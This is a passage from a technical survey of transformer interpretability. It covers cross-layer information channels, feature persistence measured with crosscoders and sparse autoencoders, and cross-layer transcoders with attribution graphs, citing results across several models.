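The same channel has limited capacity. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a list of objects, repeated it in a different order with one missing, and had it name the missing object. When they set three S-inhibition components to values suited to the right answer's position, accuracy on three objects rose from 64% to 86%. With eight objects, the altered model reached about 51%, roughly what the unaltered model achieved with four. At around nine or ten objects, the regions that represented different positions began to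 break up. They found no comparably narrow channel between previous-token and induction heads, so not all links between distant layers work this way.

Like slot A in the ten-layer example, signals this narrow would barely show up in a comparison of neighbouring states, but a probe aimed at the right direction could read them.

Wang used the weights to find two directions that many heads share and that carry information about position. Deleting them at every layer removed 92.3% of GPT-2 small's copying ability and 89.5% of Pythia-6.9B's, while deleting two random directions removed 0.2% in both. Copying clearly depends on these directions, but so does predicting ordinary text, especially in the larger model. Deleting them multiplied perplexity on ordinary text by about 5 in GPT-2 small and by more than 5,000 in Pythia-6.9B.

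*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports what it calls weak evidence that a single behaviour may also be spread over several channels. Heads that attend to the previous token seemed to use different subspaces from one another.

### When a later layer erases the value

A value stays readable only until something cancels it. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, measured this in a four-layer model. For a write b and a later state a, they computed

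projection ratio = (a · b) / ‖b‖²,

which is 1 if the write is fully present and 0 if nothing is left along its direction. If b = (4, 0) and the later state is (0.5, 3), the ratio is 2/16, or about 0.13.

Janiak and colleagues measured how much of one layer 0 head's output remained in the residual stream at later layers, as a ratio to the original output. The ratio stayed near 1 through layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed about 90% of the original output. When the researchers removed the layer 0 head's output from the value inputs of those six heads, the ratio stayed at 0.91. The erasure therefore depends on a connection from layer 0 to layer 2 that skips layer 1.

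A probe trained on that head's output would work after layer 1 and fail one layer later. Erasure also distorts direct logit attribution, a common shortcut in circuit analysis that applies the unembedding to a single component's output, much as the logit lens applies it to a whole state. In the sentence "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", this method indicated that the early head favoured "bottom" over "top". But the attribution stayed the same when the head received unrelated text, so the head wasn't using the sentence to choose between the two words. Across ordinary text, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution.

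This example comes from one head in one small model. *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* describes something similar, where a few strong features persist across layers until a later layer removes them. How often this happens in large models is an open question, and the answer affects where to put a probe.

### Facts in two steps and words planned ahead

To answer some questions, a model must finish one lookup before it can start another. To name the official language of the country whose capital is Lima, it has to get from Lima to Peru and then from Peru to Spanish. If it does both while processing a single token, the layer that retrieves "Spanish" must come after the one that retrieves "Peru". A model could store both facts and still fail because "Peru" became available too late. The second lookup could happen in the next layer or fifteen layers later, so the required order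 doesn't determine how far apart the two steps are.

In Anthropic's experiments with the Jacobian lens, removing such intermediate concepts changed the output, which showed that they can affect the answer. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, note that circuits for multi-step questions in Gemma-2 2B look similar to those in Claude, a far larger model, so the mechanism is less likely to be specific to one model.

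Hanna and Ameisen study planning, which also needs intermediate steps. They count a model as planning only if it represents a future word and that representation causes it both to produce the word later (forward planning) and to write a context that leads up to the word (backward planning). Decoding the future word with a probe isn't enough, since the model might not be using the information the probe finds.

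The tests covered five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", but only because "accountant" comes next. All the models did well when the right article was "a". The two smallest always chose "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

To see how a model chooses between "a" and "an", Hanna and Ameisen replaced its MLPs with sparse stand-ins and traced which features influenced which. Features for "accountant" were active before the article. Switching them off made correct "an" answers less likely, and multiplying them by five corrected many wrong ones. Both changes had almost no effect where the answer was "a", the more common article. When they froze all the other features, changing the "accountant" features had much less effect. Most of the influence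 therefore ran through intermediate features that promote "a" or "an", in a chain of at least two steps.

Rhyming couplets test planning over a longer stretch. In the larger models, features for the rhyming sound appeared at the end of the first line. Near the end of the second line, other features made the model attend back to that point and retrieve the sound. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the original rhyme's features there and boosted those of a different rhyme. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% accuracy on ordinary rhymes. The models were therefore planning forward, but they showed little sign of planning backward, since the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did.

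For most of the second line, the rhyme is represented at a token the model has already processed, so a monitor that reads only the newest token could miss it. In this case, distance across the text matters more than distance across layers.

### How far to trust a traced circuit

Li and Subramani tested whether circuits are consistent, meaning the same parts recur across examples of a task, and specific, meaning a task's circuit matters more to that task than other tasks' circuits do. They studied six tasks, including addition and the indirect-object task, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They used two automated methods, EAP-IG and RelP, to estimate the importance of every part on 1,000 examples per task. They defined a task's circuit as the parts that ranked in the top 10% on at least half the examples.

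| Measure | Method | Heads and whole MLPs | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of one example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| | RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLPs were consistent but hardly specific, and circuits made of neurons were the reverse. Sparse autoencoder features, which Li and Subramani tried in one model, behaved much like neurons. The two methods' head-and-MLP circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined parts, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

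These results count against treating a circuit as a separate module that does one job, but they are less relevant to individual links. Li and Subramani removed whole sets of parts, many of them MLPs that every task needs. The claim that head 3.0 feeds head 7.9 is about a specific signal that one head writes and the other reads, and both path patching and the weights support it. Such a link can be real even if both heads also serve other tasks. Claims about a circuit's size are less reliable. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that the number of components needed to account for 90% of a prediction varies by two to three orders of magnitude with the counting convention.

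Researchers also choose behaviours they expect to be able to trace. Wang and colleagues picked the indirect-object task partly because a simple algorithm solves it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used the same task and model because the answer is a single token, the prompts vary in controlled ways and earlier circuit work was available for comparison. Tasks like this, which depend on matching words across a sentence, may rely more on attention heads and links between distant layers than processing most text does. The selection could also understate such links, since a computation spread thinly over many distant layers would be hard to trace and might never be published. The traced circuits show that some behaviours depend on links across several layers, but we can't estimate from hand-picked cases what share of a model's computation depends on them.

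## Dictionaries that span layers, and how long features last

Tracing a circuit by hand explains one chosen behaviour at a time, whereas sparse dictionaries split a model's states on any text into thousands or millions of features. Researchers have used these dictionaries to estimate how many layers a feature occupies. The estimates range from a single layer to most of the model, largely because researchers use different tests for whether features at different layers are the same.

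### From one layer to several

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a dictionary for the states of one layer. Its encoder turns a state h into a long list of feature activations f, most of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the state by adding up one fixed direction for each active feature:

f = ReLU(E h + b),
ĥ = D f + c,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and E, b, D and c are learned. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total activation, so the SAE learns to use few features at a time. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first published in 2024, describes three SAEs for the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, although roughly 65% of them were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. On average, each SAE used fewer than 300 features per token and explained at least 65% of the variance in the states, so up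 to about a third of the variance was left out.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, extended the method to many layers. A crosscoder reads the states of all the layers, computes one list of activations from them, and uses that list to rebuild every state:

f = ReLU(Σ_l E_l h_l + b),
ĥ_l = D_l f + c_l.

Each feature i has one activation per token, but its own decoder direction d_(l,i) at each layer l. The loss is

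Σ_l ‖h_l − ĥ_l‖² + λ Σ_i f_i Σ_l ‖d_(l,i)‖,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty on activation.

Suppose λ is 1 and a crosscoder feature has an activation of 2 and decoder directions of length 1, 0.5 and 0 at three layers. The penalty is 2 × (1 + 0.5 + 0) = 3. Two separate SAE features with the same activation and decoder directions would have a total penalty of 2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5, which is also 3. Merging them doesn't change the penalty, so the crosscoder's loss can be compared fairly with that of separate SAEs. If the penalty used the combined length of the directions, √(1² + 0.5²) or about 1.12, the merged feature's penalty would be only 2.24. Training would then favour features that span layers, whether or not the model had such features.

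### Joint computation and persistence

Lindsey and colleagues had two reasons for expecting features to span layers. The first is cross-layer superposition. A model may have more layers than a computation has steps, so two neighbouring MLPs can each do part of one step, almost as if they were a single wider MLP. If layer 11's MLP writes 0.6 units along a feature's direction and layer 12's writes 0.4, an SAE trained on either MLP's output will find only part of the feature. An SAE trained on the residual stream after layer 12 can find all of it, which is partly why *Scaling Monosemanticity* used the residual stream.

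The other reason is that features can stay in the stream long after a layer has written them. Suppose features 1 and 2 are present at five consecutive layers, and the MLPs of the third and fourth layers combine them into feature 3, which is therefore present at the last three. Separate SAEs for each layer would list 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features, and most of the arrows between them would show only that a feature was still there one layer later. An ideal crosscoder would list three features. In the ten-layer example from the first section, it would replace nine copies of slot A with one, and the link from layer 1 to layer 10 would become a single arrow. Lindsey and colleagues warn that such a simplified account may differ from what the model does.

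The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes between a feature persisting across layers and several layers forming it together. If one layer writes a feature and the next nine don't change it, the feature is present in ten states without any superposition across layers. Finding a feature at many layers is therefore not evidence that many layers computed it.

### Anthropic's 18-layer experiment

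Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream at every layer of an 18-layer model, and 18 separate SAEs for comparison. In results they describe as preliminary, the crosscoder had a much lower loss than the SAEs for the same total number of features. However, when training used a lot of computation, the crosscoder needed about twice as much as the SAEs to reach the same loss. Its more efficient use of features shows that the residual stream has much in common at neighbouring layers. This would be true simply because each layer adds its output to the stream.

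The length of a feature's decoder direction at each layer indicates how strongly the feature is present there. Most features peaked at one layer and faded before and after it, sometimes suddenly but often gradually, and many remained fairly strong at most or all layers. We would expect a gradual rise if several layers built the feature together, but also if one layer produced it and later layers amplified it. Lindsey and colleagues say that telling these apart would probably take circuit analysis.

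The directions also changed from layer to layer, which the paper calls feature drift. They were far more stable than expected by chance, but most drifted substantially, even at layers where the feature stayed strong. One feature lasted through the whole model while its direction changed rapidly. The residual connection alone would leave a direction unchanged, so other components must be changing it.

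In a smaller experiment, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream entering an MLP and on the MLP's output. The features fell into three clear groups, with some found only in the input, some only in the output, and some in both. For the shared features, the input and output directions were only weakly similar on average. MLPs may therefore copy many features into new directions without otherwise changing them.

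Drift in a feature's direction limits how many layers a monitor can cover with one probe. If the direction turned by 20 degrees per layer, always the same way, it would be 60 degrees from where it started after three layers. A probe trained on the original direction would then measure half the feature's true strength, plus interference from other features.

### The window experiment

To reduce the computation needed for training, Lindsey and colleagues tried restricting each feature to a window of K neighbouring layers. K = 1 amounts to separate SAEs, and K = 18 is the full crosscoder. The loss fell in a roughly straight line from K = 1 to K = 18. If most features lasted about five layers, it should have fallen quickly until K reached five and then levelled off. A windowed crosscoder did about as well as a smaller unrestricted one that took the same computation to train.

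This is some of the most direct evidence against a natural neighbourhood size. In this model, no narrow window captured most of the shared structure, so choosing to look three or five layers either way would be arbitrary. But the curve is an average over features, so individual features could still have definite lifetimes if those lifetimes varied widely.

The experiment also measures how well a dictionary describes the states, not which earlier layers' outputs later layers use. A feature can stay in the residual stream long after the last layer that reads it, so the result is compatible with Su and colleagues' finding that interactions between removed layers mostly faded within about ten layers.

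### Present at eight layers, read from two

A crosscoder can use a feature to rebuild many layers while detecting it from only one or two. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measured both sides. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on eight consecutive middle layers of GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. For each feature they calculated two ratios of the form

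coherence = (sum of the values at all layers) / (largest value at any layer).

Norm coherence uses the length of the feature's decoder direction at each layer. Functional coherence uses the average relative change in the feature's activation from zeroing each layer's state in the crosscoder's input. With eight layers, both ratios range from 1, when only one layer has a nonzero value, to 8, when all layers have equal values.

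Suppose a feature's decoder directions have lengths 1, 1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. Its norm coherence is 7.2/1 = 7.2. Suppose also that blanking one layer changes the feature's activation by 80%, another by 40%, two more by 20% each, and the other four not at all. Its functional coherence is (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2)/0.8 = 2. Demou and colleagues found similar averages for standard crosscoders, above 7 for norm coherence and about 2 for functional coherence.

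They see the gap as a failure to learn features that truly span layers. But functional coherence is a property of the crosscoder's encoder, since the language model runs normally throughout the test. If a feature is present in all eight states, reading one of them is enough to detect it, just as reading slot A once is enough in the ten-layer example. A score of 2 is therefore compatible with features that last eight layers, and would even be a good sign for a monitor that reads only one state.

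A standard crosscoder learns separate weights for each layer. Demou and colleagues' alternative, the fmxcoder, builds the weights for all layers from a set of shared factors, so adjusting a feature at one layer also adjusts it at the others. Its training also uses layer masking. Each layer's state has a 5% chance of being blank at the input, but the fmxcoder must still reconstruct the states of all eight layers.

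To test how well single features matched useful categories, the team used six classification tasks, such as identifying the topic of a news story or the language of a text. For each task, they picked the feature that best separated the classes in training examples, then scored it on new ones. The table gives the average F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms, and then the mean squared reconstruction error. The errors are comparable only within a row.

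| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Shared factors | Shared factors and masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 / 0.53 | 67.6 / 0.64 | 78.3 / 0.32 | 73.5 / 0.33 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 / 0.03 | 47.4 / 0.05 | 74.3 / 0.03 | 68.1 / 0.03 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 / 0.22 | 47.0 / 0.31 | 78.4 / 0.22 | 71.2 / 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 / 1.58 | 51.2 / 3.29 | 81.9 / 2.03 | 73.0 / 2.07 |

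Adding masking to shared factors raised functional coherence from about 2 to about 4. This increase is weak evidence about the language models, which were the same in every column. A feature that depends on one layer fails whenever that layer is masked, so masking directly favors features that depend on several layers. In further tests on Pythia-410M, coherence rose steadily with the masking rate. Without masking, it stayed at about 2 even when the team cut the number of parameters to an eighth.

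With the same number of parameters as the standard crosscoder, shared factors raised F1 by 11 to 31 points and cut reconstruction error by roughly 30 to 50%. This suggests that a feature's directions at different layers are related closely enough to share a description. Functional coherence stayed at about 2, so the better scores did not come from combining more layers. Masking lowered F1 by 5 to 9 points. Separate SAEs still reconstructed Gemma's states more accurately than any of the joint dictionaries. Each result comes from a single training run.

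Demou and colleagues also argue that features with high functional coherence tend to be more meaningful. In the masked fmxcoder for Gemma, a feature for US states and cities scored 6.9, while a digit detector scored 1.0. Their judge, GPT-4o-mini, classed between 1,195 and 3,319 features per model as clear concepts, compared with 128 to 405 for the standard crosscoder. However, this comparison changes both the factors and the masking, so the increase may not be due to greater spread at all. The judge also did not always reliably distinguish a shared meaning from a shared grammatical role.

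### How long a feature lasts

A crosscoder treats a feature as the same at two layers if it is active on the same text, even if its direction has changed. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) also required the direction to stay the same. They trained one SAE on the states of every layer, treating each state as a separate example, and expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on. Over 10 million tokens, most features were active at several layers, but on a single token most were active at only one, and that layer differed from token to token. In their main models, the variance in the layer where a feature was active was only about 1 to 10% as large within a single token as it was overall.

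Drift could cause this, because a feature that changes direction may need one dictionary entry at layer 10 and another at layer 11. To correct for drift, Lawson and colleagues used the tuned lens's translators to convert every state into the final layer's coordinates. Features then stayed active slightly longer on individual tokens, but the overall pattern was the same. The SAE's limit of 32 active features per state may also shorten lifetimes, since a feature of constant strength can drop out of the top 32 when others grow stronger.

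Other researchers train a separate SAE for each layer and match the features afterwards. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) paired features from different layers of Gemma 2 2B by weight similarity, then had a language model judge whether the descriptions of paired features meant the same thing. Starting from layers 10, 12 and 20, the similarity declined gradually but remained significant for about five layers, roughly a fifth of the model's depth.

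Before layer 10, almost no matched pairs of features had the same meaning. This may be because the SAEs used an average of 141 features per token at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4, and such uneven counts make one-to-one matching difficult. When Balagansky and colleagues chose SAEs whose counts varied less between layers, the matched features reconstructed the next layer's states much better.

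Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, counted a feature in GPT-2 small as passing to the next layer if its activation had a correlation of at least 0.95 with that of a feature there. By this test, more than half the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80% in later layers. If half of all features survived each step independently, only one in 32 would last for five more layers. Some last much longer than that would suggest. A feature for panic and anxiety passed through six layers in a row, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99.

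A feature that fails the test may have changed rather than vanished. Balcells and colleagues looked for missing features in the part of the next state that the SAE failed to reconstruct and found no sign of them. They suggest that these features may have split or merged. In one case, a feature at layer 2 responded to the word "evidence" in law, economics and science, while a related feature at layer 4 responded mainly to evidence in court.

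SAE training adds further uncertainty. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Llama 3 8B SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights shared just 30% of their features. If two dictionaries for the same layer can differ this much, many failed matches between layers probably come from differences between the dictionaries, not from changes in the model's features. Measured lifetimes may therefore be too short.

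Lifetimes also depend on the kind of feature. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports that, between the first layer and the second, the directions of single-token features were 10.7 standard deviations more similar than random pairs, compared with 4.0 for features that respond to several unrelated things. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) follows one feature in Gemma-2-9B and estimates that it forms and works mainly in layers 26 to 29. In a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells instead of text, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) found that only 2 to 3% of features matched one at the next layer.

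### Where new features come from

Matching can also suggest which component produced a feature. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky et al., 2025) compared each feature's direction in Gemma 2 2B with directions in the previous state and in the outputs of the layer's attention and MLP. A feature whose only close match was in the previous state had probably been there already, while one whose only close match was in an attention or MLP output had probably been created by that layer. After layer 18 of 26, fewer features seemed to come from MLPs and more were carried over.

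Removing a feature's closest match switched the feature off much more often than removing one chosen at random from its five closest matches, so the links were partly causal. Laptev and colleagues followed features over longer distances by chaining matches between neighbouring layers, because meanings change too much to match distant layers directly. A chain breaks at the first missed match, and it cannot follow a feature that leaves one token's stream and returns when attention copies it from another token.

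Similarity between feature directions is better for detecting features that persist across layers than for detecting computation. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which a feature already in the residual stream and a feature in an MLP's output together predicted a feature in the stream's next state. They then removed the MLP feature and counted the effect as strong if the predicted feature changed by at least two standard deviations.

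At one layer of Pythia-160M, they found 38,125 strong effects. In 88.0% of these, neither of the two source features had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the feature they influenced. When the MLP feature did reach that threshold, 70.2% of the candidate links proved strong, so a close match is good evidence of a link, but the lack of one is only weak evidence against it. In a partial check on Gemma-3-4B, matching by direction would have missed 53.6% of the strong effects. Comparing directions can therefore miss many strong effects, even between neighbouring layers.

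### How densely to sample layers

If a feature can be read at s consecutive layers, reading every s-th layer will always catch it. Reading every k-th layer, with k larger than s, catches it with probability s/k if it is equally likely to start at any layer. If features in Gemma 2 2B last about five layers, as estimated, five or six evenly spaced readings would cover most of its 26 layers. Reading every fifth layer would miss 60% of features that last only two layers. A single reading near the middle would catch fewer than a quarter of the five-layer features, because only five of their 22 possible positions include that layer.

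These figures overstate the problem for a monitor with a known target. Its developers need only one layer where the target is readable, and they can find it by testing probes at several depths. When a feature splits into two more specific ones, its information also remains in the stream, and a probe trained at the later layer can combine the two. Short lifetimes are a greater problem for a search without a predefined target, because it may miss features that nobody thought to look for.

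*Group-SAE* (2024) proposes training one SAE for each group of neighbouring layers whose states point in similar directions, which takes less work than training one for every layer. But a narrow signal, like the one that carries a name's position in GPT-2 small, could appear or vanish between layers in the same group.

Gaps between sampled layers are a bigger problem for circuit analysis. If a feature is absent from the state entering layer 10 and present in the state entering layer 15, any of layers 10 to 14 could have written it, alone or with others. To find out which, an analyst needs interventions or a dictionary that models what each layer computes, such as a transcoder.

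## Transcoders within one layer and across layers

A transcoder is a sparse approximation of an MLP that takes the MLP's input and predicts its output using a small number of active features. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input, so it describes what a state contains rather than what a layer does to it. In a per-layer transcoder (PLT), each feature writes only to the output of its own layer's MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature can also write to the outputs of all later MLPs. This matters for locality because a CLT may use one long link where a PLT uses a chain of short steps.

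### Formulas and cost

Let x_l be the residual stream as it enters the MLP of layer l, and y_l what that MLP writes. Both kinds of transcoder begin by computing feature activations,

a_l = JumpReLU(E_l x_l),

where JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. Leaving out constant offsets, the PLT reconstructs the MLP's output from that layer's features alone:

ŷ_l = D_l a_l.

The CLT adds up contributions from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

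ŷ_l = Σ_(k ≤ l) D_(k→l) a_k.

For a model with L layers, a PLT set needs L decoder matrices. A CLT needs L for the features of layer 1, L − 1 for those of layer 2, and so on, for a total of L(L + 1)/2. For a 32-layer model, a CLT therefore needs 528 decoders, while a PLT set needs 32. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT with 65,536 features per layer on the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B. Training took 17 hours on eight GPUs, and the decoders have more than ten times as many weights as the model itself.

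A PLT can represent long links as well as short ones, because a feature at layer 3 adds its output to the residual stream, where a feature at layer 30 can read it directly. But if layers 4 to 8 write the same content again, a PLT needs new features at each of those layers, while a CLT can assign all the writes to the feature at layer 3.

Training also favours such merging. The CLTs that Anthropic trained in 2025 had a sparsity penalty of

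λ Σ_i tanh(c ‖D_i‖ a_i),

where λ and c are constants, a_i is the activation of feature i, and ‖D_i‖ is the length of all its decoder vectors joined end to end. As the previous section explained, penalising this joined length instead of the sum of the separate lengths favours merged features. The tanh function flattens out at high values, which lowers the penalty on a merged feature further. A CLT may therefore merge two matching writes even if the model computes them separately.

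### Tracing a circuit step by step

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used CLTs to explain individual predictions by an 18-layer research model and by Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its five-step method produces an attribution graph, which maps how features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt.

1. Swap in the transcoders, so that each MLP's output becomes a sum of feature contributions.
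2. Freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at the values they had when the original model processed the prompt. The only non-linear step left is each feature's own threshold.
3. Add error terms. For every MLP and token, record the difference between the real output and the reconstruction, and add it back as a constant.
4. Compute how much each feature, input token and error term contributes to each later feature and to the output.
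5. Prune the graph, keeping the nodes and links that have the most influence on the output.

The first three steps produce a local replacement model. It gives exactly the same output as the original model on this prompt, but only because the error terms make up any difference. The match is therefore not evidence that the transcoders are accurate.

Freezing makes the fourth step simple. The link from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

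A_(s→t) = a_s w_(s→t),

where a_s is the source's activation and w_(s→t) is the amount that reaches the target per unit of activation. Suppose s has an activation of 2 and writes to the MLP outputs of layers 3, 4 and 5, and t reads the stream at layer 6. If t picks up 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 per unit from the three writes, the link has a weight of 2 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 2. A PLT feature that made only the first write would have a link of weight 1, and features at layers 4 and 5 would have to supply the rest. The weights of all the links into a feature add up to its value before the threshold.

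*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is open software that computes all the links into one target with a single backward pass through the model. The calculation is exact for the replacement model, whereas earlier gradient methods only estimated these effects. Even a short prompt can have millions of links. Pruning by Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten and links by a factor of about 500.

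One of their prompts was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completed with "DAG". In the graph, features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activated features that promote their first letters, and these led to features for saying "DAG". The "Analytics" features acted mostly through features in layer 13 and later. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for one word, the features for its first letter weakened.

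### Path length, completeness and replacement

To compare graphs, the team converts the links into shares. They drop the minus signs and scale the links into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and the total influence of every node on every other is

B = A + A² + A³ + ... = (I − A)^(−1) − I,

where A is now the matrix of shares and I is the identity matrix. Because the signs are gone, a link that suppresses a feature counts as much as one that promotes it.

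The average path length is the average number of links between an input token and the output, with stronger paths counting for more. The other two scores, completeness and replacement, measure how much of the graph comes from error terms, which have no explanation. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines completeness as the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence on the output. It defines replacement as the share of influence that runs from the input tokens to the output entirely through features.

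For example, suppose that the output gets 75% of its input from one feature and 25% from an error term, and that the feature gets 80% of its input from a token and 20% from another error term. The replacement score is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. The completeness score gives the output a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.75, so it is (1 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.8)/1.75, or about 0.77. Completeness gives partial credit for each step, whereas the replacement score counts only paths with no error terms.

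The next table compares a CLT and a set of PLTs for the 18-layer model, each with 10 million features in total.

| Measure | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement | 0.61 | 0.37 |

Ameisen and colleagues list these figures beside example graphs for single prompts, but they also found that CLTs did better on average over 260 short texts.

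The large gap in replacement scores comes mostly from the CLT's shorter paths. If a share c of the input at each step comes from features or tokens, a share of about c^n avoids errors along a path of n links. This gives 0.80^2.3, or about 0.60, for the CLT and 0.78^3.7, or about 0.40, for the PLTs. Both are close to the actual scores. The calculation is rough because it treats all steps and paths alike, but it suggests that the CLT captures each step only slightly better and gains mainly by having fewer steps. Having fewer steps is an improvement only if the model itself doesn't take the steps that the CLT leaves out.

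CLTs also have many more parameters than PLTs with the same number of features. Ameisen and colleagues report that, with the same training compute, CLTs did better than PLTs on some measures and about equally well on others. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind later repeated the comparison in a joint project introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. In GPT-2, CLTs generally had higher replacement scores than PLTs with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically higher.

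The joint project also found that a replacement model can imitate the original more closely but have a less complete graph. The researchers fine-tuned a set of PLTs, each with an added linear connection, to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to GPT-2's. The divergence between the two models' predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. The scores also depend on the text, which makes them hard to compare across different sets of prompts. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* reports that both completeness and replacement scores rose as conversations grew longer, but does not establish why.

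### Seven Copenhagen features become one step

Ameisen and colleagues use the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model should complete with "Denmark", to show how a CLT shortens paths. The PLT graph contains a path of length seven made up entirely of features for Copenhagen, each activating the next. The CLT graph replaces all of them with features at layer 1 that write to many later layers.

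Such chains may exist because the residual stream grows with depth, exponentially in many models, so a write of fixed size becomes a smaller share of what later layers read. Later layers may have to write "Copenhagen" again to keep it readable. In the ten-layer example from the first section, the number in slot A stayed readable without later layers rewriting it, but in a real model, keeping a value readable may take a series of local steps, which a CLT would show as one long link.

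Merging the steps makes the graph easier to read and avoids a problem with PLTs, where a single missing feature can break a chain and hide everything before it. But Ameisen and colleagues warn that the CLT's causal structure differs from the model's. In the PLT graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then the city and country features reinforce each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph shows none of this. If the model does work this way, the CLT produces the right answer through a mechanism the model doesn't use.

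On an undisturbed prompt, the CLT and the PLTs can reproduce the same MLP outputs, but they imply different results if something interrupts the chain. Suppose an intervention removes "Copenhagen" from the stream at layer 5. If the PLT account is right, later layers should stop writing Copenhagen because they have nothing left to amplify. In the CLT account, those writes should continue because the feature at layer 1 has already determined them. An analyst choosing where to intervene needs to know which account is right.

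### Testing the graphs against the model

A stricter test replaces all the model's MLPs with CLT reconstructions, without error terms or freezing. With the largest CLT, the 18-layer model gave the same top prediction as the original about half the time. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match would probably be better on ordinary text, which contains many easy tokens. This CLT's normalised reconstruction error averaged about 11.5% across layers, and such errors can compound as each layer receives slightly wrong input. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7% even with 30 million features.

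Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether the graphs predict the effects of interventions. For 20 prompts, they switched off every feature in turn and measured how much the activations of later features changed. The rank correlation between the influence predicted by the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. Few pairs of features had a large predicted influence but no effect, or a large effect but no predicted influence.

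However, part of this agreement is close to automatic. The researchers froze attention patterns during the intervention and held MLP outputs at set values in the range of layers where they intervened. As Ameisen and colleagues point out, this makes a direct link between two features nearly the same calculation in the graph and in the experiment. Indirect effects, where one feature changes a second, which then changes a third, are a more informative test of the graph, but the correlation of 0.72 combines them with direct effects. It also ignores sign, so it doesn't show whether the graph correctly predicts that a feature promotes or suppresses another.

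Interventions on single prompts gave broadly similar support. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, the graph had separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a final 6 led the model to answer 98, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. But suppressing the features for a final 9 produced 91, whereas 6 + 6 would suggest 92. In many such experiments, the team had to push features to negative values because setting them to zero did not change the output enough. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

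In the broadest test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the local replacement model and to the original, then compared the effects at later layers. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, which means that the part of the replacement model's response perpendicular to the original's was about three quarters as large as the part aligned with it. The match got worse with each further layer, especially in the size of the effects. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation causes the errors in size. A graph is therefore less reliable for tracing an effect through many layers than through the next one or two.

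The PLTs' cosine similarities were broadly similar to the CLT's. The PLTs' normalised error was lower one layer after the change, though in the largest PLTs it then grew slightly faster. So the CLT had shorter paths but was not clearly more faithful.

### What frozen attention leaves out

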